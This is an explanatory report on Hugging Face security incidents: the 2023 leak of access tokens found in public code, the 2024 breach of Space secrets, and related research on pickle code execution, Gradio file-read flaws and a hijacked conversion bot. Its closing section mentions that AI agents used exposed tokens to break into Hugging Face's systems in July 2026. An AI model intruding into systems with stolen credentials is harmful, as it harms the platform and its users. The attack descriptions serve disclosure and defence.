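# Hugging Face security incidents: the exposed API tokens of 2023 and the Spaces breach of 2024

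## What Hugging Face access tokens and Space secrets open

Hugging Face hosts artificial intelligence models, the datasets that developers train them on, and small web applications called Spaces. In November 2023, the security company Lasso Security found 1,681 working Hugging Face access tokens that users had written into public code. On May 31, 2024, Hugging Face disclosed that someone might have gained unauthorized access to secrets for users' Spaces, which users had kept in the storage the company recommended for them.

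### The Hub and its tokens

Hugging Face's hosting service is called the Hub. Every model, dataset or Space on it has a repository, a folder tracked by Git, the system most programmers use to record changes to code. Each recorded change is called a commit, and old commits stay in the history. A repository belongs either to one user or to an organization, which is an account shared by a company, university or research group. In mid-2026 Hugging Face said the Hub had more than 2 million models, 1.5 million datasets and 1.5 million Spaces. *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed* (Lanyado, 2023), Lasso Security's account of its search, reported 500,000 models and 250,000 datasets at the time of the first incident.

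A person signs in to the Hugging Face website with a password, while a program uses an access token, a string beginning with "hf_" that the user creates in the account settings. *User access tokens*, the company's guide, describes several ways to present one. Git accepts the token in place of a password, the company's Python libraries take it as an argument when they fetch a model, and some services require it in the header of a web request. The string alone is enough in each case, so anyone who has copied it can do whatever the token permits its owner to do.

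In late 2023, users usually chose between a read token and a write token. A read token lets a program download any repository that the token's owner can read, including private ones. A write token also lets the program create new repositories and change any that the owner can change.

Both kinds also work on the repositories of any organization the owner belongs to, within the limits of the owner's role there. Hugging Face's *Access control in organizations* lists four roles. A member with the read role can look and download. A contributor can also create repositories, and can edit only those. A member with the write role can create repositories, edit any file, and rename or delete any repository in the organization. An admin can also manage members. A write token therefore can't change an organization's files if its owner has only the read role, but it puts all of them at risk if the owner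 has the write role.

If a developer creates a write token for a weekend project, and their account also has the write role in their employer's organization, anyone who copies the token can change the employer's models. That person can check what the token gives access to by sending the Hub a "whoami" query. According to Lanyado, the query returns the token owner's name and email address, the token's permissions, and the owner's organizations with their role in each.

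An older kind of token, the organization token, belonged to the organization as a whole. The page on roles still lists the organization's API token among the settings that even a read-role member can see. When many people share a credential, it is hard to tell afterwards who used it. Hugging Face had deprecated these tokens by November 2023. They could no longer be used to write, and the company's Python library refused them at login, but Lanyado found that a small change to the library's login function got around the refusal and that the tokens could still download private models. Hugging Face fixed this after the report.

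Hugging Face added fine-grained tokens later, in the first half of 2024. The owner of a fine-grained token chooses which repositories it covers and which actions it allows. Hugging Face's announcement gave the example of a user who works with an outside organization. An ordinary write token would also give access to everything else the user can reach, while a fine-grained token can be limited to that organization's repositories, so a leak exposes less. Hugging Face now recommends that users put only fine-grained tokens into production software and create a separate token for each application, so that they can cancel one without breaking the others.

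### Why write permission endangers people downstream

Other people's programs download files from the Hub automatically, often long after anyone last looked at the repository. According to Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation*, the library downloads the latest version from a repository's main branch unless the programmer specifies a revision. If an intruder replaces a file on that branch, programs using the default receive the new file the next time they download it, without anyone choosing to install it. Programs that request an exact commit keep receiving the old file, but the programmer must have specified that commit before the file was replaced.

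An intruder could replace a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training and uses to compute its output. The model would still load and run, but some of its answers would change. An intruder could also alter a dataset, which security researchers call training data poisoning. This is slower because it has no effect until someone trains a model on the altered data. The fault is then in a different model, perhaps on a private server, where its origin is hard to trace.

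The most direct harm comes from files that run code on the downloader's computer. Many model files use pickle, a Python format for saving objects and the default for weights in the PyTorch library. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python carries out as it loads the file. Those instructions can import a function and call it with arguments the file's creator chose. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* demonstrates a doctored file that runs a command and then returns the expected data, so the load appears normal. An attacker could use the same method to copy passwords or install software, with all the permissions of the program that loaded the file.

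Hugging Face developed a safer format, safetensors, which holds only the weights, but it has not replaced pickle. In *SafePickle*, Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026) counted more than 1.3 million pickle-based files among uploads to model repositories over two quarters, compared with about 900,000 in safetensors. The Hub scans uploaded pickle files for suspicious imports, but Hugging Face warns that the scan is not foolproof. Users may also discount its warnings, since about 98% of the files flagged as unsafe are false alarms, according to *SafePickle*.

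Repositories can also include code openly, as Python files. Some models have unusual designs that the standard libraries cannot build, so their developers supply the code alongside the weights. To load such a model, a user turns on an option called `trust_remote_code`, and the library downloads and runs the files. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) examined around 45,000 repositories with custom code across five hosting platforms. One threat it describes is an attacker hijacking a trusted maintainer's account or token. The attacker adds harmful code to a well-known repository, and users turn the option on because they recognize the name.

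Much of the standard advice, including Hugging Face's own advice on pickle, is to load files only from users and organizations one trusts. This protects against a stranger who uploads a malicious model under a new account, but not against one who has stolen a trusted organization's write token. Both research papers describe this as a danger to plan for, not as a record of attacks that have taken place.

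Signed commits give some protection against a stolen token, but only if someone notices when a commit is unsigned. Hugging Face's *2024 Security Feature Highlights* (2024) explains that Git lets anyone who can push to a repository put another person's name on a commit. Authors can sign their commits with a private cryptographic key, and the Hub then marks them "Verified". A thief who has the token but not the key cannot produce that mark.

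An outsider with a read token can download the private models and datasets of the token's owner and of the owner's organizations. These may include models a company has not released, or data it never meant to release. Such a leak is less dramatic than tampering with a public model, but in one respect harder to repair. The owner can restore an altered model from its version history but cannot take back a downloaded copy.

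### Spaces and their secrets

A Space is a running program with a web page, usually a demonstration of a model. A visitor types a sentence or uploads a picture and sees the model's output. Many Spaces use Gradio, Hugging Face's open-source library for building such pages. The program's source code is in an ordinary Git repository on the Hub, and everyone can read and copy the code of a public Space, according to Hugging Face's *Spaces Overview*. The Space rebuilds and restarts whenever someone pushes a commit.

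These programs often need credentials. A Space may have to open a private model, save results to a dataset, or send a question to another company's paid service. A developer in a hurry can type the credential straight into the source code, which makes it a hard-coded token. Hugging Face tells users not to do this, and provides a settings page where they can save variables and secrets instead. Variables are for ordinary configuration, and anyone can see them. Secrets are for tokens, keys and passwords. After the owner saves a secret, the settings page no longer displays its value, and a person who duplicates the Space does not get it.

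When a Gradio Space starts, Hugging Face's servers pass it each secret as an environment variable, a named value that the operating system gives to a running program. The source code contains only the name, which the program uses to look up the value when it needs it. Static Spaces consist of web pages with no program running on a server, and according to the same guide, both their variables and their secrets are available to JavaScript in the browser. Taken literally, this means any visitor could read them.

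### One token in two places

An example in Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation* shows the difference well. A Space generates images and uploads them to a dataset on the Hub, so it needs a token with write permission. Suppose the developer first writes the token into `app.py`, the Space's main file:

```python
token = "hf_..."
```

The Space is public, so anyone who opens the file can read the token. Any copy that another user makes of the Space also contains it. If the developer notices the mistake and deletes the line, the token can still be read in an earlier commit in the repository's history. Because all such tokens start with the same three characters, an outsider can find this one with a text search, without knowing that the Space exists. Lasso Security's researchers found their tokens by searching the Hub and the code-hosting site GitHub.

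Now suppose the developer creates a new token, saves it as a secret named `HF_TOKEN`, and changes the code:

```python
import os
token = os.getenv("HF_TOKEN")
```

A visitor who reads `app.py` learns only that a token exists and what the developer called it. The running program has access to the token's value, as do Hugging Face's systems, which store and deliver it. Anyone who can push a commit to the Space can also get the value by changing what the program does with it. A stolen write token can therefore expose a Space's secrets, which may include more tokens.

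An outsider without such access needs something to fail, which may be the developer's own code. A program that prints its settings for debugging leaves them in its log, and Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026) found in *Your Space is My Zone* that any Hugging Face user could read the logs of any public Space, even though the website showed the log button only to the developers. Hugging Face masked only strings beginning with "hf_" in those logs, so the token in this example would have stayed hidden, but a key to another company's service would not. They also found Spaces that passed visitors' text to the operating system without checking it, which could let a visitor run commands and read the environment variables.

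A flaw in a library can expose a Space's secrets even when the developer's own code is sound. In December 2023 the security company Horizon3.ai reported flaws in Gradio that let outsiders read files on the server and so obtain a Space's secrets. Hugging Face soon fixed the library, but a Space generally keeps its original Gradio version until its owner upgrades it. Horizon3.ai's later account, *Exploiting File Read Vulnerabilities in Gradio to Steal Secrets from Hugging Face* (Security Boulevard, 2024), describes Spaces that were still vulnerable to the old flaws in June 2024. Horizon3.ai did not know whether anyone had used them in the breach disclosed that May.

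The remaining possibility is a failure of the platform, which holds the secrets of every Space. A careless line in `app.py` exposes one developer and that developer's organizations, while an intruder inside Hugging Face's systems could collect credentials from many developers at once, including careful ones. Moving a token from code to a secret is still the right choice because it removes the easiest way to steal the token, but the developer then depends on how well Hugging Face protects stored secrets.

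### Revoking and rotating

Revoking a credential makes it stop working, while rotating it replaces it with a new one, which the owner must then put into every program that used the old one. The owner of a Hugging Face token can do either from the account settings, and by 2026 Hugging Face also let anyone who found a leaked token revoke it. The company can also revoke tokens itself, and after the 2024 breach it revoked tokens that it believed the intruder might have seen.

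Hugging Face could not cancel every secret in the store. A Space secret may be an OpenAI key, a database password or a credential for any other service, and only the issuer or the customer who holds it can cancel it. ITPro's *Hugging Face issues warning after detecting 'unauthorized access' to its Spaces platform* reported that the company advised users to refresh any key or token, and noted that thieves could sell stolen keys for services like OpenAI's. Protecting credentials for other services depended on each user reading the notice and acting on it.

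Rotation also fails if the leak is still open. Horizon3.ai pointed out that an owner of an outdated Gradio Space who replaced every secret but kept the old library would expose the new ones too. Revoking a token doesn't undo what someone has already done with it, so an organization that finds its write token in public code also has to check whether its files have changed. Tenable (2025), a security company, found a privileged Hugging Face token hard-coded in a public project and could not get the maintainers to fix the problem. It advised users to treat every model from the three affected organizations as untrusted until someone did.

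## November and December 2023: Lasso Security finds 1,681 working tokens

Bar Lanyado, a researcher at Lasso Security, spent November 2023 searching public code with colleagues for Hugging Face tokens, and published the results on December 4. Lasso, based in Tel Aviv, had launched on November 20 with $6 million in funding, according to SiliconANGLE's *Samsung backs $6M round for LLM cybersecurity startup Lasso Security* (2023). It sells software that helps businesses control how their staff use large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.

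Lanyado wanted to know whether leaked tokens could lead to three dangers listed by OWASP, a nonprofit that ranks common software security risks: attacks through a component that other people's systems depend on, poisoning of training data, and theft of models.

### How the researchers found the tokens

GitHub lets users search code with a regular expression, a pattern that matches any text of a given form. A pattern covering both user tokens and the older organization tokens returned about 2,400 results, but GitHub displayed only the first 100. To see the rest, the researchers ran a separate search for every possible pair of letters after the tokens' fixed prefix, such as "hf_aa" and "hf_ab". Even counting only lowercase letters, there are 676 pairs, so each search would return fewer than four of the 2,400 results on average, far below the limit.

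Hugging Face's own search was harder to use because it accepted only fragments of text, not regular expressions, and matched them loosely. A search for "hf_aa" also returned tokens with an "a" in just one of the two places. The researchers adjusted their searches, scanned again, and reported that they had found all the tokens on both sites. However, they could find only what the two search functions returned, which excluded tokens in private repositories or on other websites, so the study gives a minimum for the number of leaked tokens.

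A string that looks like a token may already have been canceled by its owner, so the researchers checked each one with the "whoami" query. They used the email addresses it returned to warn the owners, and the other details to list every model and dataset, public or private, that each owner could reach.

*Meta AI Models' Vulnerability Exposed Through API Token Breach*, an unsigned rewrite of press coverage, adds figures that Lanyado did not publish. It puts the total at 1,976 tokens, of which 1,681 worked, with 1,326 on GitHub and 370 on Hugging Face. The last two numbers add up to 1,696, which is 15 more than the number of working tokens. Fifteen working tokens may have appeared on both sites, but that is a guess. If the split is roughly right, nearly four in five of the working tokens were on GitHub.

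### What the figures count

| Lasso's figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 1,681 | Working tokens on GitHub and Hugging Face |
| 723 | Organizations' accounts that the tokens gave access to |
| 655 | Users' tokens with write permission |
| 77 | Tokens, among the 655, with write permission to organizations |
| 14 | Datasets the researchers could change, each with tens or hundreds of thousands of downloads a month |
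| Over 10,000 | Private models the researchers could have downloaded |
| Over 2,500 | Datasets "associated" with those models |

It is unclear which total the 655 write tokens were counted from. Lanyado introduces the number with "among these accounts", just after mentioning 723 organizations' accounts, but users' tokens cannot be a share of organizations' accounts. The 655 is probably a share of the 1,681 working tokens, which would mean that 39% of them had write access. Lanyado may instead have counted only the tokens of users who belonged to one of the 723 organizations, in which case the full number of write tokens would be higher.

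The 77 tokens matter more to people other than their owners, because anyone holding one could change what an organization publishes. The other 578 presumably gave write access only to their owners' personal repositories. Lanyado does not say how many organizations the 77 tokens covered. The number could be higher or lower than 77, since one token can reach several organizations and several tokens can reach the same one.

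The tokens also may not all have given the same level of access. Lanyado told an interviewer for BankInfoSecurity's *API Flaws Put AI Models at Risk of Data Poisoning* (2023) that a Google token had contributor rights. An attacker could have used it to publish a malicious model under Google's name but, under Hugging Face's rules for that role, could not have edited Google's existing models there. If Lanyado counted this token among the 77, at least one of them gave much less than full control.

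Lanyado claims full read and write access to three organizations by name: Meta's Llama 2 organization, BigScience Workshop and EleutherAI. Llama 2 was Meta's openly downloadable language model. BigScience, a research collaboration, developed the Bloom model, and the research group EleutherAI developed Pythia. The summary of findings also lists Hugging Face's own repositories under full access, but Lanyado gives no details. According to the unsigned rewrite, one token could write to Meta's Llama repositories and two could write to those of Pythia and Bloom, while the tokens for Microsoft and VMware could only read. This fits Lanyado's account, whose only Microsoft example is a download. The tokens seem to have given very different access to Meta, Microsoft, Google and VMware, which many headlines listed together.

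The dataset figures are also imprecise. With 655 write tokens, the researchers could surely change more than 14 datasets, so the 14 are probably only the heavily downloaded ones. It is unclear whether the 2,500 datasets were private, or what "associated" means. Lanyado's warning of danger to "millions of users" seems to be based on download counts, which overstate the number of people because one program may download the same model many times.

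Louis Columbus wrote in a VentureBeat story, reposted by CloudTweaks (2023), that more than 50,000 organizations relied on Hugging Face. By that count, the exposed tokens affected about 1.4% of them.

### How the press reported them

Several news outlets misreported the 655 and 77 figures, mostly in ways that made the exposure sound worse. BankInfoSecurity reported that the vast majority of the 723 accounts had write permission, apparently by comparing 655 with 723. TechTarget's *Exposed Hugging Face API tokens jeopardized GenAI models* reported the 655 users' tokens as belonging to 655 organizations, and Techzine's *Hackers could edit popular LLMs through exposed API tokens on Hugging Face* described them as 655 accounts. TechRadar's *Millions of Meta LLama AI platform users could be at risk* changed the 655 to "most" of the tokens and said that all of these belonged to 77 organizations.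 DailyAI's *API tokens exposed on Huggingface and GitHub a huge risk* (2023) described the 77 as tokens with "full account permissions". SecurityWeek's *Major Organizations Using ‘Hugging Face’ AI Tools Put at Risk* avoided these errors by quoting Lasso's sentence verbatim.

Lasso's figures show only that 77 tokens had write permission to an unknown number of these organizations. A reader of BankInfoSecurity would draw a much broader conclusion, that outsiders could have tampered with the models of nine in ten of these organizations.

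The unsigned rewrite also credits Bloom and Pythia to Meta, probably because Lasso's headline lists "Meta-Llama, Bloom, and Pythia" together. This mistake hides the fact that leaked tokens put three separate groups' models at risk. Two of those groups were research projects with far fewer resources for security than Meta.

### What Lasso did with the access

Lanyado published three screenshots to show that the Meta token worked. In the first, a search of the meta-llama organization for a model called "test" finds nothing. The second shows the researchers creating a repository with that name, and in the third the same search finds it. They did not alter Llama 2, which is in the same organization. Lanyado does not mention asking Meta's permission.

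The demonstration proves that an outsider with the token could publish under Meta's name, but by itself it does not prove that the outsider could have edited Llama 2, since a contributor can also create repositories. The evidence for that stronger claim is the "whoami" query and Lanyado's statement that the access was full, which there is no particular reason to doubt. Testing the claim by editing Llama 2 would have meant carrying out the attack that Lanyado was warning about.

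The two actions Lanyado describes beyond searching, checking and listing were creating the test repository and downloading a private Microsoft model. The researchers did not report changing any existing model or dataset. Lanyado writes that they were able to "steal" over ten thousand private models (the quotation marks are Lanyado's), and CloudTweaks likewise writes that they had "the opportunity" to do so. TechRadar reported the theft as fact and said under its headline that training data "was compromised", though Lasso claimed neither.

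The exposure of private models was still serious. The head of one startup told VentureBeat that training its models cost $65,000 to $75,000 a month in rented computing, and a thief with a read token could have copied them for free. Lanyado also proposed that OWASP rename "Model Theft" as "AI Resource Theft", because the same tokens gave access to private datasets.

Neither Lasso, Hugging Face nor the news coverage at the time reported any malicious use of the tokens. Techzine concluded that the researchers seemed to have reached the leaks in time, but DailyAI wondered whether they had been the first to find them. That doubt is reasonable, because the researchers used search functions that were open to others, and Lanyado does not say how long the tokens had been public. Tampering with a well-known model would at least leave a commit in its history, which the owner could check. But if a thief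 only downloaded private files, the downloads would look like the token owner's own, and Hugging Face did not say whether it had checked its records for signs of this. The claim in the VentureBeat story that Lasso helped Hugging Face "dodge" an attack therefore goes further than the evidence.

### The organization tokens that could still read

The private Microsoft model was exposed by a different weakness, in Hugging Face's own system, because deprecated organization tokens still gave read access. Hugging Face's *Login and logout* explains that, in an older version of the Python library, the login function stops with an error if given one of these tokens.

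That check ran in open-source code on the user's computer, so Lanyado could get past it with a small edit. Attempts to write still failed, which suggests that Hugging Face's servers were refusing them, but the researchers downloaded the Microsoft model with one of the tokens they had found. An attacker could probably have skipped the library and sent the token in a plain web request.

Old organization tokens still worked after the announcement, until Hugging Face fixed the flaw following Lasso's report. An organization that had read the announcement could easily have assumed that a copy of its token in public code was harmless. Hugging Face removed organization tokens completely in 2024.

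Press accounts tended not to distinguish the flaw in organization tokens from the exposure of users' tokens. BankInfoSecurity announced that Hugging Face had fixed the flaw, which was true of the organization tokens. The 655 write tokens were users' tokens working as designed, and the remedy was to revoke them. SecurityWeek reported that Hugging Face deprecated organization tokens during Lasso's investigation, essentially removing write access to the affected repositories. Lanyado says the deprecation had already been announced, and it did not limit users' tokens.

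### Revocation on the day of the warning

Lasso wrote to the affected users and organizations, asking them to revoke the tokens and delete them from their code. According to Lanyado, many did both on the day of the report, including Meta, Google, Microsoft and VMware. Lanyado doesn't date the report, but it must be Lasso's private warning, sent between the start of the search in November and December 4, because the post published that day already describes the revocations. Lanyado does not name EleutherAI or BigScience among those that acted the same day.

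Hugging Face told TechTarget that it had invalidated every token the researcher had detected, which would include those whose owners ignored the warning. It did not give the date.

The speed of the response suggests that the organizations hadn't known their tokens were public. Lanyado told BankInfoSecurity that even companies with high levels of security were unaware of the exposure, and that the team had expected to find many tokens but was "extremely overwhelmed" by the number.

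### Who should have caught them

Lanyado blamed developers for writing tokens into their code, but also blamed the platform, warning in the post that Hugging Face and similar services "aren't taking active actions" to secure tokens their users have exposed. Lanyado wanted the company to scan public code constantly and either revoke the tokens it found or notify their owners. GitHub already revoked credentials it had issued when a user pushed them to a public repository.

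Hugging Face told TechTarget that the tokens were exposed "due to users posting their tokens" on the Hub, GitHub and other sites, and it recommended that nobody publish a token on any code-hosting platform. It also promised to give companies on its enterprise plan finer control over what their tokens could do, and to work on detecting malicious behavior. It said it was talking to GitHub and others about keeping working tokens out of public repositories.

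The two positions are compatible, since Hugging Face was explaining how the tokens became public and Lanyado was asking why they stayed usable afterwards. Lanyado has the better case on the second question. Hugging Face's tokens are easy to recognize, a small team had found well over a thousand working ones within a month using ordinary search functions, and Hugging Face could cancel all of them at once. Automatic revocation breaks any program that depends on the token, but a warning by email does not.

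Hugging Face may have had some safeguards in place at the time. Techzine mentioned that the company offered notifications about tokens at risk of exposure. BOINC AI's *Secrets Scanning*, a third-party copy of older Hugging Face documentation, describes a bot called the Spaces Secrets Scanner, which looked for hard-coded secrets and opened a discussion when it found one. The copy is undated, so the bot may have come after Lasso's study. If it was already running, it was not enough, since the researchers still found working tokens on Hugging Face. Judging by its name, it also covered only Spaces, and most of the tokens were apparently on GitHub.

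Lasso had a commercial interest in raising alarm. Lanyado recommends a security product that inspects code as developers write and review it, and the page ends with a button to book a demonstration. That interest may explain words like "groundbreaking" and "unprecedented", and it is a reason to read the claims about millions of endangered users with some care. But it doesn't cast much doubt on the central finding, because Hugging Face confirmed that the tokens existed when it said it had invalidated them, and it did not dispute the number in its statement. The figures for organizations and private models come from Lasso alone.

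Hugging Face's own site now does much of what Lanyado asked for. According to *Secrets Scanning*, Hugging Face scans each push for hard-coded secrets and emails the user when it finds one that works.

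## May and June 2024: unauthorized access to Space secrets

On May 31, 2024, Hugging Face published a short notice titled "Space secrets security update". The credentials at risk were in Hugging Face's own storage, unlike the tokens exposed in 2023, which were in public code.

### What Hugging Face announced

Hugging Face said its team had detected unauthorized access to the Spaces platform earlier that week, "specifically related to Spaces secrets". It had "suspicions that a subset of Spaces' secrets could have been accessed without ...", according to the text quoted in TechTarget's *Hugging Face tokens exposed, attack scope unknown*. ITPro reported that the access was restricted to Spaces, but in the passages that news outlets quoted, Hugging Face did not say it had ruled out access to its other systems.

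By then the company had revoked a number of its own access tokens that were among those secrets. SC Media noted that the affected users received an email before the notice appeared. Hugging Face must have had some idea which secrets were at risk, since it was able to pick out tokens to revoke. Yet it also recommended that users refresh "any key or token". TechTarget took this broad advice as a sign that the attack could be large, but it may just have been a precaution in case the company had not identified every secret at risk.

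The only emails Hugging Face mentioned were to users whose tokens it had revoked. A developer whose Space held an OpenAI key but no Hugging Face token may therefore have received no email, even though the company could not cancel that key for them.

The company also brought in outside forensic specialists to investigate and to review its security policies. It reported the incident to law enforcement and data protection authorities, as Kovacs wrote in *Secrets Exposed in Hugging Face Hack*. These steps suggest that Hugging Face took the intrusion seriously, but they don't show that the intruder stole anything, because a company can make such reports on suspicion alone.

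### How suspicion became theft in the headlines

Bleeping Computer's headline made the strongest claim, and digests such as SoS-VO's *AI Platform Hugging Face Says Hackers Stole Auth Tokens From Spaces* carried it to other sites. Hugging Face had not said that anyone stole tokens. Gülen (2024), in *It's official, HuggingFace was hacked*, wrote that the hack had allowed cybercriminals to access members' secrets. Kovacs's headline presents the exposure as fact, but the article says that the intruder "may have exposed" secrets. OECD's *Hugging Face Spaces Platform Breach Exposes Authentication Secrets* (2024), an incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, presents the exposure as certain throughout.

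The stronger version was still in use in 2026, when Gu and colleagues wrote that the access "compromised multiple users' secrets", citing only the 2024 notice. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, read the same notice more carefully. In their view, it supports a "bounded claim" that Hugging Face detected access involving its secret store and treated the credentials there as potentially exposed. The notice does not establish that the intruder took every secret or misused any.

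The headlines may still be right, because an intruder who reaches a store of passwords will usually copy them. Hugging Face thought this likely enough to revoke tokens, even though doing so would have broken any program that relied on them. But nothing the company has made public confirms or rules out copying.

### What Hugging Face did not disclose

SC Media asked how many users the incident affected and where the intrusion came from, and TechTarget also asked for comment. Neither had an answer when it published. The main gaps were these:

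- **The route.** Users could not tell whether the fault was in Hugging Face's systems or in software that their own Spaces ran, and so whether replacing their secrets was enough.
- **The duration.** Hugging Face gave the week in which it detected the access, but not when the access began. Someone who had deleted a Space in April could not know whether its old secrets were at risk.
- **The scale.** The company gave no number of users, Spaces or secrets, as The Hacker News (2024) also pointed out.
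- **The intruder.** Hugging Face did not say who it was, or whether anyone had used a secret from a Space.

Hugging Face said it would continue to investigate "any possible related incident", but it does not appear to have published an explanation since. About two years later, Gu et al. and Kenney et al. still relied on the original notice and gave no cause for the breach.

### The remedies

Hugging Face announced several changes along with the breach, some of which it had made in the few days since detecting the access. The changes address quite different failures. Hugging Face called them "other significant improvements", so they do not necessarily show what went wrong.

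The company removed organization tokens, which it said would make activity easier to trace and audit. With only users' tokens left, each action can be traced to one account. The removal also ended the risk from the old tokens that Lasso had used to download a private model.

Hugging Face introduced a key management service (KMS) for the stored secrets, a system that keeps encryption keys apart from the data they lock. In a typical arrangement, the platform stores each secret only in encrypted form, so an intruder who copies the database or an old backup gets unreadable text. When a program needs a secret, the platform sends a request to the KMS, which checks that the requester has permission and then decrypts the secret or the key that locks it. The KMS also logs each request, so an attempt to decrypt thousands of secrets leaves thousands of log entries. Hugging Face did not describe its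 own arrangement or say how it had stored secrets before, so the change does not show that they had been in plain text.

The company also said it had expanded its system for finding and invalidating leaked tokens. This mainly addresses the problem Lasso had found, because a scanner can find a token in public code but not one that an intruder has copied from a private store and kept.

Fine-grained tokens became the default. They limit what a thief can do with a stolen token, though they don't prevent theft. The change did not convert existing tokens, so Hugging Face asked users to consider switching.

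Finally, Hugging Face planned to end the older "classic" read and write tokens, so that nobody could keep using a broad token out of habit. Without giving a date, it said this would happen in the near future, once fine-grained tokens could do everything the classic ones could.

### Why encryption does not protect a running Space

A key management service (KMS) protects a secret in storage, but a program can't log in to a database with an encrypted password. The platform therefore has to decrypt each secret before the Space starts and pass it to the program as an environment variable. After that, anyone who can run a command inside the Space, or read the right file on its server, can get the secret without contacting the KMS. The KMS log would show only the legitimate request made at startup.

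An intruder could also take over the part of the platform that starts Spaces. That system needs permission to decrypt secrets, so the intruder would have it too. The KMS log might reveal the intrusion, but only if someone noticed an unusual number of requests.

A stricter design never gives the program the secret. In Kenney and colleagues' system, the program names the service to contact, and a separate component adds the credential to the outgoing request. In a September 2026 test, a program made an authenticated request to GitHub while a search of its environment variables found no credential. All 16 security checks gave the expected result, but the test was small, and the researchers work for the company that makes the system. An intruder who controlled the program could still send requests through it without seeing the credential. Hugging Face's list of remedies did not include a design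 of this kind.

### A Space that ran strangers' code

Hugging Face pledged to use the incident to strengthen its entire infrastructure, which researchers had already given it reasons to do. The Stack's *Hugging Face left with split lip* commented that most executives would say the company should have done so long before.

In February 2024 the security company HiddenLayer showed how an outsider could take over the Space that ran an official Hugging Face service for converting models from pickle to safetensors. A visitor entered the name of a public repository, and the Space loaded the pickle file and saved its weights in the safer format. A bot account called SFconvertbot then sent the repository's owner a pull request, a proposed change that the owner could accept or refuse. Loading a pickle file runs any code in it, so a visitor could make the Space run any code by asking it to convert a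 doctored model.

HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* describes how its researchers tried this on their own copy of the converter and then on the live service. Their model made the live Space contact a server they controlled. The bot's token was in an environment variable, so the same code could have read it and sent it out, but the researchers stopped before taking it.

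A thief with that token could have sent pull requests to any public repository under the bot's name, though the repository's owner would still have had to approve each change. Owners were used to trusting the bot, which had made 42,657 contributions, and Google and Microsoft had accepted some of its changes. HiddenLayer's press release *Supply Chain Vulnerability Impacts Millions of Users on the Hugging Face Platform* (2024) mentions 905 models from Google and Microsoft, but this is the number the two companies hosted, not the number the bot had changed.

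HiddenLayer also argued that an attacker could alter the converter itself so that it tampered with every model later visitors submitted and collected the tokens they entered to convert private repositories. The evidence for this is weaker, because the researchers tested the idea in their own Space, where a change to the running program survived a page refresh.

### Access to other customers

HiddenLayer's attack gave access to the credentials of one Space. In early April, the cloud security company Wiz reported that it had used its own account to access systems that served other customers.

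Wiz began with the service that lets people try a model on Hugging Face's servers. The researchers uploaded a doctored copy of GPT-2, an old language model, and asked the service to run it. Code in the file gave them a command line on the machine. From there they queried an Amazon service that gives a machine its credentials, and used those to get a token for the whole cluster, the group of machines that ran the models. With that token they read further credentials stored in the cluster. Programmers also call these "secrets", but they are different from the secrets users save for Spaces.

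Wiz's accounts of its researchers' access differ. In its main post, Wiz writes that they "could gain" access to other customers' models. In a shorter summary, it states that they gained access to other customers' models, Spaces and datasets.

The second finding concerned Spaces directly. The researchers found that a running Space was fairly well isolated, but commands that a developer supplied for Hugging Face to run while building the Space ran in a different environment. From there, the researchers could reach an internal registry, a store of packaged programs ready to run, which Hugging Face also used for other customers. They could download and overwrite every package in it. Wiz did not discuss Space secrets, but if an attacker replaced the package for someone else's Space, the platform would presumably run the attacker's program and give it that Space's secrets.

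Hugging Face replied that it had resolved all issues related to the exploit. It had also begun using Wiz's products to monitor its cloud systems, so both companies had an interest in how the fix was judged.

### Old versions of Gradio

Horizon3.ai had reported two flaws in Gradio to Hugging Face in December 2023. Gradio sends visitors some files, such as a picture the model has just made, and should take them only from certain folders. The first flaw was a faulty check on a temporary folder, which let a visitor fetch files from elsewhere on the server. The second let a visitor call Gradio's internal functions, including one that copied any file into the temporary folder for download. Linux presents a running program's environment variables, which include a Space's secrets, as a file, so either flaw could expose them. Horizon3.ai demonstrated this at the time on its own test Space.

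Gradio's developers fixed the first flaw within three days and the second within about a week. The fixes did not reach existing Spaces, because a settings file in each one generally kept it on its original version of Gradio, a safeguard against new versions breaking old programs. The second flaw affected even the last release of Gradio 3, and some developers had not moved to Gradio 4 because it was a major rewrite.

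On June 2, two days after Hugging Face's notice, Horizon3.ai restarted its test Space. The Space was still running the December version and exposed its secrets again, according to the company's account on Security Boulevard. The researchers then checked which versions other Spaces used and found that "a substantial portion" were out of date. They gave no number and did not report attacking any of those Spaces.

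They told Hugging Face the same day. Between June 3 and June 9, the company added rules to its web application firewall, a filter that inspects requests before they reach a Space and blocks those that look like known attacks. The rules covered the two flaws Horizon3.ai had found and four similar ones that other researchers had reported. Horizon3.ai kept trying variations of the attacks, and Hugging Face adjusted the rules in response. On June 7, Hugging Face emailed the owners of outdated Gradio Spaces and changed its website to recommend an upgrade.

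The firewall could protect all the old Spaces at once without breaking them, whereas the emails worked only if thousands of people acted on them. But the Spaces behind the firewall still had the flaws. Horizon3.ai thought the rules would stop only unskilled attackers using published tools, and that others would eventually find a way around them. It advised upgrading, requiring visitors to log in, or no longer keeping secrets in Gradio Spaces. Gu and colleagues later counted 139,475 applications on Hugging Face and two other platforms that still ran outdated libraries with known flaws.

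### Whether any of these was the way in

None of these weaknesses is known to have caused the breach, and Horizon3.ai did not claim that its own finding had.

The timing is some evidence that the intruders did not get in through Gradio. Hugging Face started blocking these attacks only after Horizon3.ai's report of June 2. If its investigators had already traced the intrusion to old Gradio versions, they would presumably have blocked the attacks before then and told users to upgrade. However, they had been at work for only a few days and may not have found the route yet. Gradio's developers wrote in an advisory on one of the four other flaws, GCVE's *GHSA-M842-4QM8-7GPQ* (2024), that they knew of no one using it against users. That is weak evidence, since such an attack could easily go unnoticed.

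The shared registry that Wiz found would have been useful to an intruder seeking the secrets of many Spaces, but Hugging Face had said in April that it had fixed the problem. HiddenLayer's attack would have yielded the bot's token and perhaps tokens that visitors typed in, which is a poor match for "a subset of Spaces' secrets". Hugging Face may have introduced a KMS because it was worried about the stored copies, but a KMS is also a sensible improvement after almost any breach involving secrets.

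## June 2024 to December 2026: new controls, continuing leaks and another intrusion

After the Spaces breach, Hugging Face made tokens easier to limit and cancel and relied on automatic scanning to catch tokens that users published by mistake. Researchers still found thousands of credentials in public files on the Hub. In July 2026, AI agents used some exposed tokens while breaking into the company's systems.

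### The controls now in force

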